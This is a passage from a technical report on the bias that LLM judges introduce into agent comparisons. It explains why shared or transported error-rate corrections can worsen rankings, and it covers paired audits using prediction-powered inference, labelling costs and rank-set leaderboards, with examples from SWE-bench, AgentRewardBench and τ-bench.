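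### A shared correction keeps the judge's order

Suppose a developer corrects the scores of agents A and B with the same FPR and J. Subtracting one corrected score from the other cancels the FPR and leaves

corrected gap = (q_A − q_B) / J

If J is above zero, the corrected gap has the same sign as the judged gap, so the agents stay in the same order. They can become tied, however, because developers usually clip corrected rates below 0% or above 100% to the nearest limit. With a TPR of 85%, every judged score above 85% becomes 100%, so agents with judged scores of 88% and 92% tie.

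The earlier judge that was lenient toward the weaker agent, B, scored A at 55% and B at 62.5%, although their true success rates were 60% and 50%. Its false acceptance rates for the two agents average 25%, which gives a J of 0.60. Correcting both scores with these figures puts A at 50% and B at 62.5%, so B's false lead grows from 7.5 points to 12.5.

The correction also adds no evidence about which agent is better, because it divides both the gap and its random error by J. Uncertainty about J widens the interval further. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that no method can avoid this division if it uses one set of error rates for both models. Equal error rates multiply the true gap by J, so only dividing by J restores it. If the models' error rates differ, the division also magnifies the effect of that difference.

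### Borrowing another agent's error rates

A developer often has labelled runs from the old agent, o, but none from the new one, n. A *transported correction* adjusts the new agent's judged score with the old agent's error rates. By the earlier decomposition, the new agent's judged score is FPR_o + J_o·p_n + δ, where δ is the effect of unequal error. Subtracting FPR_o and dividing by J_o gives

corrected p_n = p_n + δ/J_o

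The correction removes the shrinkage, but it also divides δ by J_o. Since J_o is less than 1 for any imperfect judge, δ gets larger.

The judge that was lenient toward A accepts 40% of A's failures, 10% of B's and 85% of either agent's successes, so it scores A at 67% and B at 47.5%. A developer who has labelled only B's runs will measure an FPR of 0.10 and a TPR of 0.85, so J is 0.75. The correction is exact for B, because (0.475 − 0.10)/0.75 is 50%. For A it gives (0.67 − 0.10)/0.75, or 76%, when the true rate is 60%. The correction therefore raises A's lead from 19.5 points to 26, when the true lead is 10, and the error in the comparison grows from 9.5 points to 16.

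Correcting both agents' scores with one agent's error rates can even make a correct comparison wrong. In another earlier example, the judge accepted 35% of A's failures and 25% of B's, and this leniency toward A exactly offset the shrinkage in A's measured lead. Correcting both scores with B's rates removes the shrinkage but not the leniency, so A's lead grows from the correct 10 points to 16.7.

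The correction helps when the true gap is large and the error rates are nearly equal. If J_o is 0.6, the true gap is 20 points and δ is 2 points, the judged gap is 14 points, which is six too small, while the corrected gap is 3.3 points too large. But successive versions of an agent usually differ by much less than 20 points.

### Transported corrections on three benchmarks

Li tested the transported correction on the SWE-bench version pairs and on the agents in AgentRewardBench and τ-bench. The table shows the average error in the measured gap between two agents, before and after the correction. The last column comes from simulated verdicts whose errors don't depend on the agent.

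| Data | Error with raw scores | Error after correction | Ratio | Average ratio with simulated equal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 3.8 points | 19.5 points | 5.2 | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| AgentRewardBench | 4.3 points | 6.7 points | 1.55 | 0.85 to 1.0 |
| τ-bench, airline | about 7 points | 28 points | 4.0 | not simulated |
| τ-bench, retail | about 11 points | 46 points | 4.1 | not simulated |

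The correction increased the error in 59 of 60 comparisons on SWE-bench, 58% of 180 on AgentRewardBench and all 16 on τ-bench.

Some of this damage would happen even with equal error rates, because the measured rates contain sampling noise and dividing by a small J magnifies it. In simulations with equal error rates, this noise raised the error on SWE-bench by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7 on average, far less than the observed 5.2. On AgentRewardBench, the simulated correction left the error about the same or reduced it. The observed ratio was higher than in all 200 simulations of each kind, so unequal error must have caused much of the damage. Li didn't simulate τ-bench because the method assumes one run per agent and task, and those agents attempted each task four times.

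Two errors partly cancelled in the raw SWE-bench scores. Shrinkage reduced the average measured gain, while unequal error added 6.8 points to it. The correction removes the shrinkage but enlarges the 6.8 points. Dividing 6.8 by 0.3, a typical J for these judges, gives about 23 points, which is close to the error Li observed.

Because J was so low, 35% of the corrected rates on SWE-bench fell outside the range from 0% to 100%, and Li clipped them to that range. Excluding these cases barely changed the ratio. In about a quarter of the resamples Li used to estimate uncertainty, at least one J was zero or negative, which makes the correction meaningless. The exact size of the increase is therefore uncertain.

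The damage also depended on the judge. On the SWE-bench patches that Claude Opus 5.5 graded before it stopped responding, the correction raised the error only from 3.5 points to 5.2. But without labels for the new agent, a developer can't tell how much damage the correction will do.

### Simulated agents and exam questions

Ameur and colleagues derive the error for a calibration set drawn from any mix of runs. If the judge's rates on that set are TPR_0 and FPR_0, with Youden index J_0, an agent with true success rate p gets a corrected score that is wrong by

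[p·(TPR − TPR_0) + (1 − p)·(FPR − FPR_0)] / J_0

This is δ/J_o with the calibration set in place of the old agent. The theorem assumes that the judge has the same error rates on every agent's runs of a given type. Its overall error rates then differ between agents only because the agents have different mixes of run types, and this difference is enough to make the correction fail.

One simulation applied the same correction to four agents' scores, using the judge's exact error rates on the calibration runs. The corrected success rates were wrong by 16.8 points on average. The 95% intervals contained an agent's true rate only 1.6% of the time, and the correction never produced the right ranking in 250 repetitions. Since a shared correction can't reorder the agents, the raw scores must also have been in the wrong order. The size of the differences between the agents' runs was chosen for the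 simulation, so the results can't show how often real rankings fail this badly.

Fiedler reports a case in which Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, and judges read their reasoning with the final answer removed. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. A Mistral Large judge put it 12.7 points behind, mainly because the judge recognised 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Correcting both models with Qwen's error rates divided this gap by Qwen's J of 0.38, which put Gemma 33 points behind. With a Gemma 4 judge, the correction widened Gemma 3's false deficit from 11.5 points to 21.8. The intervals for all four estimated gaps excluded zero, so a developer would have been confident that Qwen was the more accurate model.

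Comparing the judge's J for the two models would have revealed the problem in biology, where the values clearly differed, but not in mathematics, where the interval for the difference included zero. In mathematics, Gemma was actually 0.3 points ahead, but the shared correction with Mistral Large put it 8.9 points behind, again with an interval that excluded zero. The check also requires labels for both models, which sharing the correction was meant to avoid. It is worthwhile only if the developer later reuses the rates for the same models.

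Bodhwani and colleagues tried a different repair. They simulated customers with six personalities, from cooperative to skeptical, and reweighted the judge's scores by personality to match human ratings. On the data used for fitting, the correlation measuring how well the scores ranked the agents rose from 0.71 to 0.80. When they left a personality out of the fitting and tested on it, the correlation was 0.68, slightly worse than with no adjustment. This repair addressed differences between customers, not agents, but it also failed to carry over to conversations outside the fitting data.

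### Correcting by type of run

If a judge errs more on long runs, a developer could measure its error rates separately for short and long runs, then correct each group with its own rates. This works when two conditions hold, both of which are hard to meet.

The developer needs labelled successes and failures for every type of run the agent produces. Ameur and colleagues simulated 48 types by combining four lengths, four task families and three levels of tool use. They counted a type as covered if the calibration set had at least five successes and five failures of that type.

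| Calibration labels | Agent's runs in covered types | Average error after correction by type |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 21% | 18.8 points |
| 1,200 | 42% | 15.8 points |
| 2,400 | 64% | 11.9 points |
| 4,800 | 81% | 7.7 points |

Labelling a random 12% of the agent's own runs brought the average error down to about two points. The paper doesn't give the number of runs, so it isn't clear how many labels this took.

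Without labels for some types of run, a developer can only give a range for an agent's success rate. In one example, 20% of an agent's runs were of unlabeled types, and the successes in the other 80% amounted to 44.5% of all its runs. The unlabeled runs could all be failures or all be successes, so the true rate had to be between 44.5% and 64.5%. It was 52.5%. Applying the error rates from short runs to all runs gave an estimate of 43.1%, which is below this range.

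The features must also capture whatever affects the judge's errors. Length and tool use don't show whether a patch misses one case, or whether an agent keeps combining messages with tool calls. Li found the capability gradient among failed patches for the same issue, so a separate correction for each issue wouldn't remove it. A new agent can also have a habit that appears in none of the labelled runs. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) presents a method for reducing a judge's errors group by group, but warns that the method may not protect groups missing from the calibration data.

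*Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) also proposes a way to avoid collecting labels for each new model. The method uses judges' verdicts to place the model on a scale built from past human comparisons. More verdicts make the estimate more precise only up to a point, because they can't remove the uncertainty in the human scale.

### Using more judges

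Combining judges helps if their errors point in opposite directions, as they did on τ-bench. On SWE-bench, the judges were lenient toward the same agents. The majority verdict of three judges had an average error of 4.3 points, slightly worse than a single judge's 3.8. Averaging the judges' reported probabilities reduced the error to 3.0 points, but the combined score's error still varied by agent.

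Comparing the verdicts of three or more judges can also give an estimate of each judge's accuracy without labels, provided their errors are independent. Independent judges agree more often than chance only because each judge's verdicts correlate with the correct answer, so the pattern of agreement shows how accurate each one is. If the judges share mistakes, the method counts their agreement on those mistakes as evidence of accuracy.

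In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, the average error in the estimated success rate rose from 0.9 points to 3.4 as the judges' errors became more dependent on one another. Labelling a random 10% of the runs kept the average error at or below one point. An earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, which they cite but didn't rerun, found that the errors of three real web judges were substantially dependent. Two of those judges were built on the same model.

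### Labelling a random sample of each agent's runs

In a *paired audit*, a developer draws tasks at random, gets reference labels for both agents on each task, and averages the difference. Agents tend to solve the same tasks, so this requires fewer tasks than drawing a separate sample for each agent. Across the SWE-bench pairs, the correlation between the two versions' outcomes was about 0.6, which by the usual variance formula reduces the number of tasks needed by about 60%.

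The audit doesn't need a judge, but a judge can make it more precise through *prediction-powered inference*. The judge grades both agents on every task in the pool, and the audited tasks show how far its measured gap is from the true one:

estimated gap = w × (judged gap on all tasks) + (true gap on audited tasks − w × judged gap on audited tasks)

Here w is the weight given to the judge. Suppose the judge puts A ahead by 19.5 points on the whole pool. On the audited tasks, A leads by 20 points according to the judge and by 11 according to the labels. With w = 1, the estimate of A's lead is 19.5 + (11 − 20), or 10.5 points.

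This estimate stays valid whatever errors the judge makes, even if the judge strongly favours one agent or fails every long run. Because the audited tasks are a random sample of the pool, the judged gap on them equals, on average, the judged gap on the whole pool. The two judge terms therefore cancel on average and leave the true gap. A poor judge makes the estimate noisier, and setting w to zero removes the judge's influence.

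A refinement called PPI++ chooses the weight that should give the narrowest interval. Li simulated audits of 80 tasks, with these average interval widths:

| Data | Labels only | Judge with w = 1 | Judge with tuned weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 14.9 points | 19.8 points | 14.2 points |
| AgentRewardBench | 15.8 points | 17.6 points | 13.8 points |

Giving the judge full weight produced wider intervals than ignoring it did. With a tuned weight, the judge narrowed the intervals by only 5% on SWE-bench and 13% on AgentRewardBench.

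The saving is small because two similar agents have the same outcome on most tasks. The judge helps the comparison only if it can predict which tasks they differ on and which agent does better on them. The median correlation between the judged and true difference on a task was 0.21 on SWE-bench and 0.46 on AgentRewardBench. A correlation of ρ multiplies the width of the interval by √(1 − ρ²), so a correlation of 0.46 narrows it by about 11%.

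The audits did produce trustworthy intervals. With 80 audited tasks, the PPI++ intervals contained the true gap in about 94% of simulated audits on both benchmarks, close to the intended 95%. Intervals based on the judge alone contained it in 80% of comparisons on SWE-bench, 77% on AgentRewardBench and 50% on τ-bench's retail tasks. With only 20 audited tasks, PPI++ coverage fell to about 90%, because there were too few labels to estimate the best weight well. Li suggests 40 tasks as a rough minimum.

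How a developer uses the labels also matters. On AgentRewardBench, Li estimated J from the audited runs and divided the judged gap by it. The typical error stayed near six points however many tasks the audit covered. PPI++ reduced the error to 1.8 points with 160 tasks.

Fiedler's biology comparison shows a similar difference. Applying the Rogan–Gladen formula with each model's own labels gave an interval of about −64 to +53 points for Gemma's lead, because the judge's J for Gemma was close to zero. With the same labels and judge, PPI++ estimated the lead at 14.2 points, with an interval from 9.0 to 19.5. This correctly put Gemma ahead, but the true lead of 4.8 points lies outside the interval. Both judges' estimates were too high by a similar amount and relied on the same labelled questions, so the error may come from an unrepresentative sample.

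### The cost of an audit

Li calculates how many labelled pairs a developer needs to compare two versions whose success rates differ by five percentage points and whose outcomes differ on a quarter of the tasks. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap in a pool of 300 tasks, the developer needs about 217 pairs without a judge and 202 with a judge as informative as the typical one on AgentRewardBench. Each pair requires two labels, so even with the judge, the developer has to label about two-thirds of all the runs, which is 7% fewer than without it.

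These numbers are for finding out which version did better on those 300 tasks. If the developer wants to know which will do better on future tasks of the same kind, the requirement rises to 778 pairs without the judge and 613 with it. A benchmark with a few hundred tasks can't reliably detect a gap this small, even with perfect labels. Larger gaps need far fewer pairs. By the same formula, a ten-point gap needs about 190 without a judge.

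The effort needed to label a trajectory varies widely. SWE-bench's tests grade every patch automatically, so a developer using it hardly needs a judge or an audit. Audits matter most for work without such tests, where an expert may have to read a long run to label it.

Li tried to reduce the number of labels needed by labelling more of the tasks on which the judge gave the two agents different verdicts. The intervals were slightly wider than with a random sample and PPI++, at 15.0 points on SWE-bench and 14.6 on AgentRewardBench.

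A developer also cannot safely reduce the number of labels by checking an ordinary interval after every run and stopping once it looks decisive. Ameur and colleagues simulated sequences of 3,000 runs, with a check after each run. The ordinary 95% intervals contained the true success rate at every check in only 53.5% of the sequences. Intervals designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5%, but they were wider.

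An audit also inherits any flaws in its labels. If the labels come from τ-bench's database check, the audit will miss violations of the turn-taking rule, because the check does not test for them.

### Reporting a range of ranks

If an audit can't establish the order of some agents, a leaderboard can give each agent a *rank set*, the range of places it could hold. An agent's best possible place is one plus the number of agents shown to be better than it. Its worst possible place is the total number of agents minus the number shown to be worse than it.

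Suppose a comparison of four agents, W, X, Y and Z, establishes only that W is better than Y and Z and that X is better than Z.

| Agent | Shown to be better than it | Shown to be worse than it | Rank set |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | none | Y, Z | 1 to 2 |
| X | none | Z | 1 to 3 |
| Y | W | none | 2 to 4 |
| Z | W, X | none | 3 to 4 |

W and X could each be the best, so a developer might choose between them on price or speed.

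The comparisons have to account for the number of pairs tested. If the chance of any false ordering is at most 5%, all the rank sets are correct together at least 95% of the time. The sets can be wide. Huang found that small differences in rank on SWE-bench, AgentRewardBench and τ²-bench are often unresolved, so neighbouring agents' rank sets would often overlap.

The calculation must also account for related tasks. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 400 tasks from 40 code repositories. Treating the tasks as independent produced at least one false ordering in 18.8% of simulations. Treating each repository as a single unit reduced this to 3.5%.

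*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) combines rank sets with the kind of correction used in audits. The method uses a judge's predictions to narrow the sets and human preferences to correct the judge's bias. It can also certify that one model ranks above another or belongs in the top few. If the judge's predictions add little precision, their weight drops to nearly zero.

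Human labels are essential here because a rank set built only from judged scores accounts for chance but not for the judge's bias. For example, GPT-6 Sol's verdicts on τ-bench's retail tasks would have ranked the less successful agent first, with no overlap between the two rank sets.
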